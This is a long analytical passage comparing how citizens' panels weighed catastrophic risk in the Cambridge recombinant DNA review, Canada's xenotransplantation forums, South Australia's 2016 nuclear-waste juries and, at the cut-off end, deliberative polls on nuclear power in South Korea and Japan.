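The council still extended the ban by 30 days after receiving the report. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the council then ratified the board's recommendations in February 1977, after adopting 14 of 17 proposed amendments. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city's rules went beyond the national guidelines by requiring safety training and seats for laboratory technicians on the universities' safety committees.

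### What the critics said

Cambridge Day reports that the supporters of the research had the more polished argument and that the existing data were on their side. Researchers at Harvard and MIT had also run a public relations campaign, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Goldman warned that a novice may mistake such polish for knowledge. Because the more polished side also had the better data, nobody can now tell whether the polish or the data persuaded the board. But the board did not simply defer to these witnesses, since it rejected their assurance that the voluntary NIH guidelines were more than adequate.

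Park and Thacher, writing in the magazine of Science for the People, admired the board and preferred it to the "science court" others were proposing. But they doubted that other cities could count on the same result, because the choice of members depended entirely on one official's outlook. They also thought the board had left out the most important questions, including who would profit from genetic engineering, how people would use it, and how it might affect ecosystems in the long run.

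Another flaw in the remit matters more for a catastrophe. The board's formal task was to consider public health within Cambridge, but an infectious organism would not be confined to the city. If an accident there had started an epidemic, nearly all the victims would have lived elsewhere, and Cambridge residents could not give informed consent on their behalf.

### Canada's six citizens' juries

Xenotransplantation means transplanting living cells, tissues or organs from one species to another. Pigs are the most likely donors for human patients. The procedure could save some of the people who die waiting for an organ, but pigs carry viruses in their DNA (porcine endogenous retroviruses) and perhaps other viruses that nobody has identified. In a patient taking drugs to suppress the immune system, an animal virus could adapt to its new host, pass to relatives and hospital staff, and then spread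 to the general population.

In August 2000 Canada's health minister announced a public consultation, in case someone applied to start clinical trials of animal-to-human transplants. The government paid an independent body to run it. The Canadian Public Health Association's *Animal-to-human transplantation* (2001) gives the full account. A 12-member Public Advisory Group oversaw the work. Its two chairs were a transplant cardiologist and the director of a federation of humane societies. Edna Einsiedel, a University of Calgary researcher who had run earlier citizens' panels, was a member.

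Between March and July 2001, the group held six "citizen forums", which were effectively citizens' juries. For each one, the organisers invited 2,500 randomly selected households and chose about 20 of the people who replied, trying to balance age, sex, occupation and language, but not how worried people already were about disease. In Yellowknife, Aboriginal organisations selected four more. In all, 107 people took part. Those who completed the final survey were richer and better educated than most Canadians, and 69% had a degree or college diploma.

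Panellists spent about eight hours reading beforehand. On the Friday evening they watched a television documentary, and on Saturday they heard from a transplant recipient and from specialists in transplantation, infectious disease, law, ethics and animal welfare. On Sunday they talked among themselves and then stated their final positions. The Yellowknife forum followed the same pattern on weekdays. The forums shared a facilitator and a briefing paper, but they heard mostly different experts because the organisers usually found witnesses locally.

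The infectious disease specialists said unknown viruses were the greatest concern. Transplant specialists stressed the shortage of organs, and some had a professional interest in the outcome. The Halifax witness was engineering insulin-producing cells for xenotransplantation, and the Toronto witness had recently taken part in tests of modified pig kidneys. At least two of the animal welfare witnesses openly opposed clinical trials. The transplant recipients' testimony included the suggestion that patients might need protection from their own desperation.

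| Forum | Yes, with conditions | Not now | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Halifax | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Vancouver | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Toronto | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Quebec City | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yellowknife | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| All six | 49 | 20 | 37 |

One Toronto panellist left before the final vote. Of everyone who took part, 46% said yes with conditions, 19% said not now, 34% said no, and nobody supported unconditional approval.

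The Public Advisory Group concluded that a majority of informed Canadians opposed going ahead, and advised the minister not to allow xenotransplantation in humans "at this time". It also recommended that laboratory and animal research continue. Of the 106 people who voted, 57 said no or not now and 49 said yes, which supports the group's conclusion. But it would be equally accurate to report that 69 of them, or 65%, did not rule it out. Four of the Toronto panellists counted as a yes wanted to wait at least five years, which is hard to distinguish from "not now".

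### How far opinion moved

The Canadian Public Health Association describes a dramatic shift towards caution as people learned more about animal transplants. In a telephone poll of 1,519 Canadians, most of whom knew little about the subject, 65% said yes to the transplants and 24% said no. Among forum panellists, the share saying yes, with or without conditions, fell from 55% at the start to 46% by the end.

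This comparison makes the fall in support look larger than it was. The organisers only thought of asking panellists for their initial views after three forums were over, so the 55% comes from Toronto, Quebec City and Yellowknife, while the 46% comes from all six. In the three forums with figures for both dates, support fell from 30 people out of 55 to 27. Opposition rose from 15 to 27, and most of that rise matched a fall from 10 to one in the number who were undecided or gave no answer.

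Panellists received briefing papers before the witnesses spoke. The papers may have changed some minds, but nobody had asked panellists for their views before the papers arrived. The telephone poll allowed only a yes or no answer. When 73 panellists answered the same question after the forums, 42% said yes, compared with 65% in the poll. Some of this gap probably reflects what the panellists had learned, but they were volunteers and may have differed from the public from the start.

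Sunday's deliberation had some effect of its own. At the end of the day with the experts, 51 people across the six forums leaned towards yes and 51 towards no. The final vote was 49 yes to 57 no. Much of the change came from Vancouver, which began Sunday 10 to 6 against and ended it 14 to 2 against, as one might expect from group polarisation. But Halifax, which also leaned towards no, moved slightly towards yes, so groups did not always polarise, even with the same facilitator.

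### Why Cambridge said yes and Canada said no

The two panels' verdicts differed less than they appear to. Both panels let laboratory research continue and called for strict rules. The Canadians were mainly deciding whether to begin trials in people, whereas Cambridge's board never had to decide whether to put recombinant organisms into patients.

That difference changes what safeguards can do. A P3 laboratory has walls, trained staff and weakened bacteria, and the city could close it, whereas a patient with a pig's kidney goes home. Safeguards would have to include monitoring the patient for life, testing relatives, and perhaps quarantining people during an outbreak. The legal witnesses warned that current law posed serious barriers to such measures, because patients can normally withdraw their consent. Of ten possible safeguards, monitoring close contacts did least to reassure the panellists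 who completed the survey. An animal virus that had begun to spread between people might be as hard to recall as a gene drive.

Cambridge also had the NIH guidelines, published just before the council's first hearing, which the board could approve and add to. Canada had only a draft standard for xenotransplantation. Some panellists who said no cited the country's poor record in regulating its water and blood supplies, and doubted that any rules could be enforced. A person can think a risk is manageable in principle and still vote against it because she doesn't trust the people who would manage it.

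The Canadians could also compare xenotransplantation with alternatives. On a scale from 1 to 10, surveyed panellists rated it 3.9 as a way to deal with the organ shortage, compared with 9.6 for preventing disease and 9.4 for finding more human donors. If those measures could meet much of the need, it would make little sense to accept even a small chance of an epidemic. In Cambridge, the choice was whether to allow the research, and nobody was offering another way to learn the same things.

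Finally, the two bodies reached their verdicts differently. The Cambridge board had to agree on one recommendation, and attaching conditions was the natural way to get people with different fears to agree. In Canada, the panellists could vote separately, and an advisory group turned the votes into advice. The group also had surveys and letters from people who had chosen to take part, and these people were more hostile to xenotransplantation. If the group had asked the 106 panellists to agree on one answer, they might well have settled on "yes, but only when these conditions are met". That would have sounded like Cambridge's verdict but delayed trials just as long.

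### Applying the five tests

Cambridge's board learned more than Canada's panels about what the experts disagreed on. It heard rival scientists argue about whether the containment would hold, and it distinguished quick outbreaks from diseases that might appear years later. Canada's organisers asked witnesses to present existing knowledge and not to speculate, which excludes much of what a panel most needs to hear about a rare catastrophe. Most witnesses also covered similar ground, so panellists learned that the risk of an epidemic was unknown but probably did not hear two virologists argue about how large it might be.

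We cannot tell from either process how the members weighed probability against stakes, because nobody gave them numbers and then changed one. It is encouraging that the Cambridge board did not adopt Vellucci's demand for a guarantee, and that Hayes justified the weakened bacteria as a cheap precaution against an uncertain danger. In Canada, 82% of panellists raised health risks in their final positions, yet most did not rule out trials forever. They seem to have taken the risk seriously without treating every conceivable disaster as decisive, but we do not know whether they would have voted differently at an estimated epidemic risk of 1 in 1,000 than at 1 in 10 million.

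The Cambridge board had far more opportunity to question witnesses than the Canadian panellists did. The board had 75 hours and could call for documents, whereas the Canadians spent at most eight hours with their experts, including lunch and questions from the public. Some Canadian panellists still worried that companies paying for the research could influence its results, and those surveyed wanted corporate interests to have less say in the decision than any other group.

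Both sets of advice largely suited the uncertainty. The Cambridge board asked for monitoring that could reveal small failures before a large one, and Canada's advisory group wanted more animal research and proper laws before any trial. But some panellists would have agreed to trials only once scientists had established the level of risk, and supporters argued that careful tests on a few patients were the only way to get the necessary data. Such a condition can block trials permanently if only trials can supply the data.

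The Canadian forums provide unusually good evidence that another panel might have reached a different verdict. Most people in Saskatoon, Toronto and Yellowknife said yes with conditions, while most in Halifax, Vancouver and Quebec City said no or not now. Saskatoon was two to one in favour and Vancouver seven to one against, so the government would have heard opposite answers if it had held only one of those two forums. If all 106 people had voted independently with the same underlying chance of saying yes, differences this large would arise less than 1% of the time. Something about the places, the local witnesses or the discussions probably pushed people in the same room towards the same answer.

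No single witness obviously explains the pattern. Quebec City's transplant recipient could not attend, and that forum voted heavily against. But Vancouver heard from a man with a transplanted heart and was even more opposed, while Toronto leaned in favour after hearing an animal protection campaigner. Six forums that differed in so many ways are too few to isolate the effect of any one speaker.

Opinion on a later panel in Germany shifted in the opposite direction. Most members were critical of xenotransplantation at first, but a majority ended up in favour, provided that certain precautions were in place, according to *What well-informed citizens think about xenotransplantation* (Kögel, 2020). The two results don't contradict each other, because nearly two decades of further research separated the exercises. But the German result undermines the idea that learning about this technology naturally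 makes people more cautious.

There is no second panel comparable to the one in Cambridge. Two faculty committees at the University of Michigan also approved the research under the NIH guidelines, almost unanimously, but their members were academics judging work at their own university.

### Does the safety record vindicate the board?

Cambridge now has 130 biotechnology companies with permits for biological research, and Cambridge Day reports that no known public health crisis has been linked to recombinant DNA there or anywhere else. Neer says people came to realise that nature had been recombining genes all along. This suggests, but does not prove, that the board was right.

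The record is strong evidence against the highest estimates of the technology's risk, but it barely distinguishes between the lower ones. Suppose those 130 companies had each worked for ten years, and each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of causing an epidemic every year. The chance of no epidemic would be about 1 in 500,000, so a risk estimate of 1 in 100 was almost certainly wrong. But the same record would be 98.7% likely if each company's yearly risk were 1 in 100,000, and more than 99.9% likely if it were 1 in 10 million.

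But the board had none of this evidence in 1976. If a hundred boards each approved a project with a 1 in 100 chance of killing millions of people, about 99 of them could later cite a perfect safety record, even though all had taken the same terrible risk.

The record also doesn't show whether the safeguards were right. If the board had accepted the NIH guidelines unchanged, there might still have been no epidemic. If it had recommended a ban, Cambridge would have been safe too, and the research would have continued in other cities. Fifty years without an epidemic could therefore have followed a good judgement, an overcautious one or a reckless one. Working out which the board made requires evidence about what each safeguard prevented, such as how often organisms escaped from laboratories and whether the weakened strains survived. The board's request for monitoring was valuable partly because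 it could have produced such evidence.

Canada's advice is even harder to judge by its results. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada, nobody had carried out a clinical trial of xenotransplantation in the country by 2006, but that does not show that the consultation stopped one. Jones and Einsiedel (2011), who studied what Canadian institutions learned from the consultation, note that the effects of any consultation are hard to trace through the policy process. In January 2022, surgeons at the University of Maryland transplanted a genetically modified pig's heart into a patient for the first time (Kögel, 2024). Even if animal transplants eventually save many lives without spreading disease, the Canadians who said "not now" in 2001 could still have been right, since they were judging an earlier procedure with fewer safeguards and less evidence.

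## Nuclear waste: South Australia's citizens' jury of 2016

In 2016, the South Australian government asked a citizens' jury whether the state should take in other countries' nuclear waste for money. Two thirds of the jurors said it should not do so under any circumstances, and supporters of the plan blamed the witness list. The jurors had voted for many of their own witnesses, whereas the panellists in Canada fifteen years earlier had mostly heard witnesses the organisers could find nearby. The vote on witnesses became almost as controversial as the verdict.

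### The plan and its price

In March 2015 the state government set up the Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to test evidence. Kevin Scarce, a retired rear admiral and former governor of the state, led it. In his final report, in May 2016, he saw little prospect for nuclear power in South Australia but recommended that the state start a business storing and burying used reactor fuel from abroad. The state would take 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste, according to Green, in *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan*. The fuel would be kept in temporary storage for years, then moved to a concrete bunker several hundred metres underground. No country had yet opened a repository of this type and scale, so nobody could estimate the chance of a serious accident from past experience.

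The plan's attraction was money. Green Career's *Jury votes down nuclear dump* gives the Royal Commission's forecasts as $257 billion of revenue and more than $100 billion of income (all sums are in Australian dollars). *Clear-headed citizens’ jury refused to be dazzled* (Blandy, 2016) gives the projected cost as $145 billion. Richard Blandy, an economist, spoke against the plan to both of the juries that the government convened. In a post for the University of Adelaide, he explained that the forecast assumed a fee of $1.75 million a tonne and half of the accessible world market over the project's 120 years. He called the fee a guess because there was no market price for taking such waste.

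The project's finances depended almost entirely on that guess. At $1.75 million a tonne, 138,000 tonnes would bring in about $240 billion. If everything else stayed the same, and leaving aside the timing of payments, the project would lose money if the fee fell below roughly $940,000 a tonne. Blandy put the cost of building such repositories at $650,000 a tonne in Finland and $1.13 million in Sweden. A rival with Finland's costs could therefore have undercut South Australia's break-even price and still made a profit.

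### Fifty people set the agenda

The first jury met in July 2016 and had about 50 members. Its job was to read the Royal Commission's 318-page report and say which parts everyone in the state ought to discuss, not to decide anything about the waste. The newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian non-profit that designed both juries, thought that hardly anyone reads such reports and that people would suspect that a summary by the government, business or environmental groups was meant to persuade them. The foundation's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Engagement* (2016) describes the jury's product as a few pages of "cheat notes".

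Blandy and one other economist questioned the business case before this jury, while several of the witnesses defending it had helped produce it. The jurors asked what the forecast value was based on, how else the state could make money, and whether the witnesses would buy shares in the project if it were a listed company. The last question is a clever one for a novice because it tests an expert's confidence without requiring the novice to follow the model.

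Their nine-page report called for "significant additional research", according to Green Career's *Nuclear jury sets direction*. The jurors also noted that the expert witnesses disagreed about whether the project was economically viable, and that the public would need confidence in an independent regulator. The government then spent about three months consulting the rest of the state. Its staff visited 120 places, including 31 Aboriginal communities, and reported the views of more than 50,000 people.

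### The second jury and its question

The second jury had 328 members (the press usually reports 350), more than six times the normal maximum for a citizens' jury. newDemocracy had suggested the size so that the jury would visibly represent the whole state. About a fifth of the members came from outside Adelaide. The organisers selected members at random to match the population's demographic profile, but not its opinions about nuclear waste. The jury sat for six days over three weekends, ending on 6 November 2016, and heard more than 100 witnesses.

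The Adelaide jurors were asked, "Under what circumstances, if any, could South Australia pursue the opportunity to store and ..." According to a commentary published by SBS, some opponents thought the process leaned towards a conditional yes. The wording does invite people to list conditions, as the Cambridge board and nearly half of the Canadian panellists had done in their own cases. newDemocracy described the jurors' verdict as a gateway decision on whether the state should keep pursuing the idea, which is less final than deciding whether to build a repository.

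Two thirds of the jurors nevertheless answered "No" under any circumstances. A minority report attacked how the organisers had run the process. InDaily (2016), an Adelaide news site, attributes the report to 30% of the jurors.

### Two hundred names and five stickers

Haydon Manning, a political scientist and one of the witnesses, described how the jurors chose whom to hear. A stakeholder group with members from organisations on both sides of the dispute had drawn up a list of about 160 names. Jurors then suggested about 40 more, and all the names went up on a wall. Each juror had five stickers to put beside the names of the people they most wanted to hear. After the count, the organisers added witnesses to restore some balance.

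Manning thought the whole process chaotic and biased, and the organisers partly agree about the chaos. In *Choosing Expert Speakers*, a note published by newDemocracy, Carson and Schecter (2017) recall a "somewhat-chaotic session" and say it is hard for more than 300 people to decide who should address them. They also warn that jurors who choose their own experts may pick people who confirm what they already believe, or celebrities they have seen in the media.

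Another weakness of the ballot was that it did not require the winners to cover every topic or to disagree with one another. If every juror used all five stickers, 1,640 stickers were spread over about 200 names. Suppose 200 opponents of a plan and 100 supporters vote this way. The opponents choose economists who dislike the plan, and the supporters choose scientists who think it is safe. Each side might get a fair share of the witnesses overall, but the economics panel would contain only opponents and the safety panel only supporters. Jurors would then hear very little argument between experts on the same question.

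The four economics witnesses whom the jurors elected all opposed the nuclear waste plan. The safety panel had eight speakers. Ian Hore-Lacy, who was one of them, says in *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* that all eight were positive. He worked for the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, so he may have been inclined to hear agreement, but he had no obvious reason to invent it.

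DemocracyCo, the company that ran the jury, then added three witnesses. Emma Lawson, its chief executive, said she was filling gaps. Before voting for witnesses, jurors had listed what they wanted to learn, and none of the witnesses they elected could explain the financial modelling, the regulation or the effects of radiation on health. But in InDaily's *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process* (2016), juror Joanne Waters said DemocracyCo had asked to "even up the witness ratio", and another juror, Brett Aylen, felt "a little bit manipulated". A third was comfortable with the additions, though she suspected a slight bias in the plan's favour. Equality by Lot's *Testimonies of bias by members of the 2016 SA Nuclear Waste Jury* (2018) discusses a piece in which a juror later described a blunt attempt to control the witness list, contrary to the published rules.

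Lawson and her critics could both be right. Tim Johnson was the obvious person to explain the financial modelling, having managed it for the Royal Commission at the engineering firm Jacobs, but he unsurprisingly supported the plan, so filling the gap also changed the balance. The organisers' mistake was probably doing this after the vote. Aylen said he would have found it more acceptable if they had announced beforehand that they might add people.

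### Who spoke, and for how long

On the second weekend the organisers ran five expert panels: two on safety and one each on trust, economics and consent. Each panel held three 90-minute sessions, and jurors could attend three panels of their choice. The eight speakers on Hore-Lacy's panel had five minutes each, which left about 50 minutes for questions. He estimates that 200 to 220 jurors attended his panel, so more than 100 never heard the panel that was most reassuring about accidents.

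Johnson faced four opponents on the economics panel, but Blandy reports that jurors put most of their questions to Johnson, so his disadvantage was smaller than the number of speakers makes it look. Supporters also had other chances to speak. Scarce and the premier, Jay Weatherill, addressed the jury on its first day, and a speaker gave the whole jury an overview of the proposal before the panels. After the panels, several Aboriginal women addressed the whole jury.

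A critic in InDaily objected that Blandy had no record of publishing on the economics of nuclear fuel, and that the other three opponents also lacked specialised knowledge. Goldman would count this against them, since credentials are one of the few things a novice can check. But Johnson, who did have the expertise, was defending his own firm's work. On economics, the jurors therefore had to choose between a specialist with a stake in the answer and generalists who had mostly made up their minds before they arrived. Blandy says the first jury had heard from him mainly because he had been writing columns against the dump.

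The generalists' best arguments required little specialist knowledge. Richard Denniss, chief economist of the Australia Institute, a think tank, asked why no other country would enter the market if the profits were so large, and why the mining company BHP was not offering to pay for the next stage of research. Barbara Pocock, an emeritus professor, pointed out that the repository would be 20 times the size of Finland's. Anyone can follow these objections, and a juror can judge whether the plan's defenders answer them well.

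### What the organisers regretted

Lyn Carson, newDemocracy's research director, published a frank review, *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*. She writes that the fourth day went very well. Jurors sat in groups of seven and told each other what had influenced them, then moved to new tables and did it again. They then wrote down the best arguments on each side and produced a good draft. The fifth day ran late, which cut into the time for writing. Carson blames "significant timing errors on the final two days" for a final report that fell below the usual standard, although she still thinks it showed insight.

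Late in the process, some jurors formed a faction and put red dots on their name tags to signal that they were voting no. Carson thinks this amounted to announcing that no argument would change their minds, and she compares it to wearing a "GUILTY" badge on a criminal jury. newDemocracy noted about 30 comments from people who felt intimidated. An official advisory board responsible for checking that the juries were fair also mentioned concern that some jurors had pressured others while writing the report. The board, quoted in InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016), called the size of the jury "unprecedented" and said that it had "proved problematic".

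Many members also arrived distrusting the government. Carson says that much of the publicity material it had handed out across the state seemed to promote the plan, and that jurors produced examples of it as proof that the outcome was already fixed. On the first day, speakers defended how the Royal Commission had worked instead of explaining what the state would build, what technology it would use or how much radiation there would be at ground level. Jurors therefore knew less than the organisers had intended when they framed their questions and chose witnesses to answer them.

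With hindsight, Carson would have run seven separate juries of 40 to 50 people for three or four days and then brought them together. This would have made it harder for one faction to influence the whole jury. If the seven had also heard different witnesses and voted before they met, comparing their votes would have shown how much the verdict depended on which witnesses a jury heard.

### Why the majority said no

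The jury organized its report around the themes of consent, economics, trust and safety. These overlap, but the majority's main reasons can be sorted by whether better evidence about accidents would have answered them.

| Theme | What the majority argued | Would proof of a tiny accident risk answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Aboriginal elders had refused, and the choice would bind future generations irreversibly | Mostly not |
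| Economics | The fee and the market share were guesses, and competitors were already appearing | No, except for the cost of accidents |
| Trust | The state had mishandled earlier projects, and regulators lacked independence and money | Only if jurors believed the people offering the proof |
| Safety | Accidents happen in every industry, and the waste would have to cross the sea | Largely |

Consent was central to the jurors' reasoning. They wrote that "The Elders have said NO" and told the government to stop ignoring them. InDaily's *Nuclear citizens' jury* (2016) adds that they quoted Weatherill's statement on national television that a dump would need the explicit consent of traditional owners. Carson believes that only four of the 328 jurors were Indigenous. Most of the jurors who gave this reason were therefore not defending their own veto, so it is hard to dismiss the reason as self-interest.

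In their report, the jurors cited the four elected witnesses, Blandy, Denniss, Pocock and the environmental scientist Mark Diesendorf, to support their doubts about the economics. They also argued that being first in a market can be a disadvantage, giving the example of MySpace, the social network that Facebook overtook. On trust, they recalled the collapse of the State Bank in 1991, a scandal over a deal with Motorola, and poor environmental standards at Radium Hill, a uranium mine that closed in 1961.

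Safety mattered least in the majority's own summary, which notes that some jurors did not consider it a predominant issue. The summary gives no probability for an accident and states that accidents are inevitable in any industry. This is true of minor accidents but does not show that a catastrophic one is likely enough to matter. A better point was that Johnson, when questioned, had said the business case did not include the cost of accidents. The jurors got this from the plan's main defender, which is good evidence that they were questioning the witnesses closely and not just listening to their favourites.

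Even so, accounting for accidents would not have changed the forecast much unless they were both very costly and fairly likely. Suppose there were a 1 in 20 chance of a $100 billion accident over the life of the project, which gives an expected cost of $5 billion. Cutting the disposal fee by $100,000 a tonne, about 6%, would cost nearly $14 billion. On purely financial grounds, the jurors were right to worry more about the fee. The comparison leaves out people's reasons for giving extra weight to irreversible harm, but the majority stated those mainly as a matter of consent. Many jurors thought they had no right to make such a decision for future generations.

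The verdict is therefore weak evidence about how lay people handle a small chance of disaster. The experts who disagreed most sharply in front of the jury were arguing about prices, and a juror could have accepted every accident figure the safety panel gave and still voted with the majority.

The majority's reasons also do not fully match its verdict. Three of its objections could be met, since elders can change their minds, a customer can sign a contract at a known price, and a parliament can fund a regulator properly. These objections support "not unless", which the remit question allowed, better than "under no circumstances". Distrust may explain the gap, because a condition is worth nothing to someone who expects the government to break it. The argument about future generations also rules the plan out under any conditions. But the majority opposed even further investigation, the cheapest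 and most reversible step on offer, on the grounds that the plan already looked bad enough to stop spending public money on it.

### Did the witness list cause the verdict?

There is some evidence that the makeup of the expert panels contributed to the majority's decision. The majority explicitly cited the economics panel, which had four opponents of the plan and one defender. It gave less weight to safety, on which the largest panel was reassuring. Hore-Lacy blames selection bias for the slant on economics, and the advisory board acknowledged the public criticism.

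But the first jury had reached similar doubts about the economics after hearing several of the plan's own analysts. The second jury elected the four economists, so the lopsided panel may have reflected the jurors' scepticism as much as it caused it. The organisers' additions cannot explain the result either, since they made the list more favourable to the plan. After the verdict, newDemocracy's executive director, Iain Walker, said that critics who had accused it of manufacturing consent for the dump should "eat their words".

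The most important comparison is with public opinion beforehand, which depended heavily on the question asked. Friends of the Earth Australia (2016), which campaigned against the plan, quotes two results from the government's own consultation report. In telephone surveys, 31% of South Australians supported storing and disposing of other countries' waste in the state, 53% opposed it and 16% were unsure. But when researchers asked a representative sample of about 4,000 people whether the state should continue to explore the idea, 43% were in favour and 37% against.

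On the first question, 63% of those who had an opinion were opposed, which is within sampling error of the jury's two thirds. By that measure the jurors ended up about where the public already was, and the witnesses and deliberation may have changed their views very little. Measured by the second question, their views changed a lot. The remit question falls between the two and matches neither exactly, since it asked about pursuing an opportunity to store waste.

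Polls published by interested groups also gave different results. SACOME, the state's mining and energy lobby, reported 41.6% in favour and 38.3% opposed in *Nuclear polling shows more South Australians in favour of storing spent fuel*. The Australia Institute's *South Australians remain opposed to nuclear waste dump* reported 37.2% support in a March 2016 poll of 1,077 people.

Self-selection could account for any remaining gap. The minority report criticised the organisers for announcing the question before they asked for volunteers, which gave opponents a reason to come forward. Carson replies, in effect, that strongly held views were no more common on the jury than in the wider community, at around 5%. That would be about 16 jurors. But a jury with a representative share of people with strong views can still have too many who are mildly opposed, and demographic quotas would not correct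 this.

The consultation figures show how strong self-selection would have to be to explain the jury's result if nobody changed their mind during the six days. If the public's views on further exploration are the right starting point, opponents would have had to be about 3.4 times as likely as everyone else to take up a place for two thirds of the jury to be opposed. If the starting point is instead their views on storing waste, 1.8 times would be enough. Among people who sent in feedback on their own initiative, 64% opposed further exploration, which implies that opponents were about three times as likely as others to send it. Giving up three weekends after receiving an invitation is different from filling in a form, so the effect on the jury may have been smaller, but self-selection of a size seen elsewhere could explain much of the result.

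Distrust of government was also common before anyone heard a witness. In the representative sample, 43% were not confident that the government could regulate new nuclear activities, and 38% were.

The witness list probably sharpened the economic argument, and may have increased the majority or made its wording harsher. A balanced economics panel is unlikely to have produced a majority for the plan, because the objections about consent and trust did not depend on economists. Since jurors attended different panels, the organisers could have learned more by recording who attended which and comparing the votes of those who heard the economists with the votes of those who didn't. This test would still have been imperfect, because jurors chose their own panels.

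### What the government did

Within days of the verdict, the opposition leader, Steven Marshall, withdrew his party's support for the plan, saying it had "State Bank written all over it". Nigel McBride, who led the state's main business group and favoured the plan, said in InDaily's *DUMPED* (2016), "Between the Liberals and the citizens’ jury, the thing is dead."

Weatherill was slower to give up. *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission* (Parliament of South Australia, 2016) records that on 15 November he told parliament the government would not change policy or the law "at this time" but remained open to the idea. He contrasted the jury's verdict with the 43% who wanted to keep exploring, and did not mention the 53% who opposed storing the waste. He said that if both main parties supported the plan again, the state would hold a referendum and the local Aboriginal community would have a final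 veto over any site on its lands. He presented the referendum as a response to the jury's distrust of government, since it would leave the decision to the public.

In June 2017 he agreed that the plan was "dead". InDaily's *There's no foreseeable opportunity for this* quotes him giving the lack of bipartisan support as his reason. In the Parliament of South Australia's *Parliamentary Procedure* (2017), a member of the upper house complains that the government had left the state in limbo for six months. It is hard to say how much the jury contributed. It gave the opposition a popular reason to abandon the plan, but an election was due in 2018, and Marshall might have found another reason anyway.

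### Britain's committee on existing waste

The United Kingdom's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management, which worked from 2003 to 2006, faced a different decision. It had to recommend what to do with waste that British reactors and weapons programmes had already produced. Nobody could answer "under no circumstances", because refusing to choose would have left the waste in surface stores. The committee had citizens' panels and specialists appraise the same options for storing or burying the waste. It recommended burial deep underground, with secure storage in the meantime, and wanted communities to volunteer to host a site.

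Asking both groups about the same options showed where they disagreed, and whether they disagreed about how an option would perform or about which qualities mattered most. In Adelaide, the witnesses mostly addressed separate topics, and the jurors then gave a single answer to the whole plan. The British participants also had to compare one risk with another. South Australians who voted no were declining a new risk for their state, while the used fuel, and whatever danger it posed, stayed in the countries that had produced it.

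## Nuclear reactors: South Korea in 2017 and Japan in 2012

Two national governments have held deliberative polls on nuclear power. Participants in both rated safety as their most important consideration, but they reached seemingly opposite conclusions. In August 2012, 17 months after the Fukushima accident, 285 Japanese participants moved towards giving up nuclear power altogether. In October 2017, 59.5% of 471 South Korean participants voted to finish building two reactors.

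### Why the governments asked

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power and scrap two reactors under construction, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The work was 28.8% complete and had already cost $1.4 billion, and local people expected jobs and money from it. When Moon halted the project, there was an outcry, according to Participedia, an online archive of public participation. He then promised to respect the result of a deliberative poll. The reactors' operator expected the three-month pause to cost about $88 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

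*Why deliberative polling?*, published beforehand in the Korea JoongAng Daily, argued for asking the public because the decision involved values, and technocrats deciding alone would have to choose whose values to apply.

In Japan, officials and power companies had made nuclear policy with almost no public involvement. After Fukushima, the government called a national debate on three options for 2030, in which nuclear power would supply 0%, 15% or 20 to 25% of electricity. Nuclear power had supplied 26% in 2010, according to The Japan Times' *nuclear option nixed by 50 on energy policy poll* (2012). The debate included a poll, public hearings and written comments. *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy* (White, 2015) quotes Fishkin describing the poll as the first that any government had commissioned before a national decision. The organisers had little time, since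 the government announced the programme on 29 June and held the poll on 4 and 5 August.

| | South Korea, 2017 | Japan, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Finish two reactors or stop for good? | How much nuclear power in 2030? |
| Participants | 471 | 285 |
| Recruitment | From 20,000 people surveyed, with quotas for sex, age and opinion on the reactors | Volunteers from 6,849 people surveyed by telephone |
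| Reading | 70 pages, with a chapter by each side | 46 pages from the organisers |
| Meeting | Three days | Two days |
| Speakers | Advocates for each side | Eight invited specialists |

### What the Koreans read and heard

The Korean panel had quotas for opinion, a safeguard that most panels lack. Of the 20,000 people in the first survey, 5,981 were willing to take part. The committee running the poll drew 500 of them, giving supporters, opponents and undecided people each their share of places, so neither camp could win simply by volunteering in greater numbers.

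Each participant received a sourcebook with four chapters. The committee wrote the first two, on how the poll worked and on the science and history of nuclear power, and each side wrote one of the other two. In a random half of the copies, the committee reversed the order of the two sides' chapters. This was an easy precaution against order effects, and comparing the votes of the two groups of readers would also show whether the order mattered.

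A panel of nuclear experts checked the numbers in the sourcebook, but nobody reviewed the other arguments. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017), which wanted the reactors finished, said both sides had agreed to print unresolved objections as footnotes. It complained that, of its side's 19 objections to the opponents' chapter, the opponents had accepted two, footnoted five and left out 12. This is one side's account, but it shows a weakness in letting advocates write the material, because each side can refuse corrections that would hurt its case.

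There were also 11 online lectures, one on the process and one from each side on each of five topics. The society also objected to the sixth lecture, in which the opponents attributed 1,368 deaths to the Fukushima accident. They said nobody could determine how many people had died from radiation, so the figure probably included deaths from other causes, such as the strain of evacuation. If so, the dispute was partly about which deaths to count, and a sentence explaining this would have helped participants more than hearing the two sides disagree about the figure.

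The sides also disagreed about who could speak. According to the pro-construction delegation (2017), the committee asked the government to stop state research institutes and the reactors' operator from working for the delegation's side. This was defensible because public bodies can give one side money and staff that a citizens' group can't match, but it also kept away people who knew a lot about the reactors. The Korean Nuclear Society still complained about limits on experts after its side had won, so the complaint wasn't just an excuse for losing.

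The participants met in the city of Cheonan from 13 to 15 October. They held three sessions on the general case for each side, safety and the environment, and economics, followed by a fourth for final discussion. In each session the advocates gave presentations, participants talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and then everyone reconvened for questions. Each group prepared one question for each side. The side had two minutes to answer, its opponents had two minutes to reply, and the first side had one more minute. With about 50 groups, answering every question would have taken roughly eight hours a session, so most must have gone unanswered. Participants complained that they had too little time to talk, and that drafting their one question used up much of it.

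### Two answers from the same people

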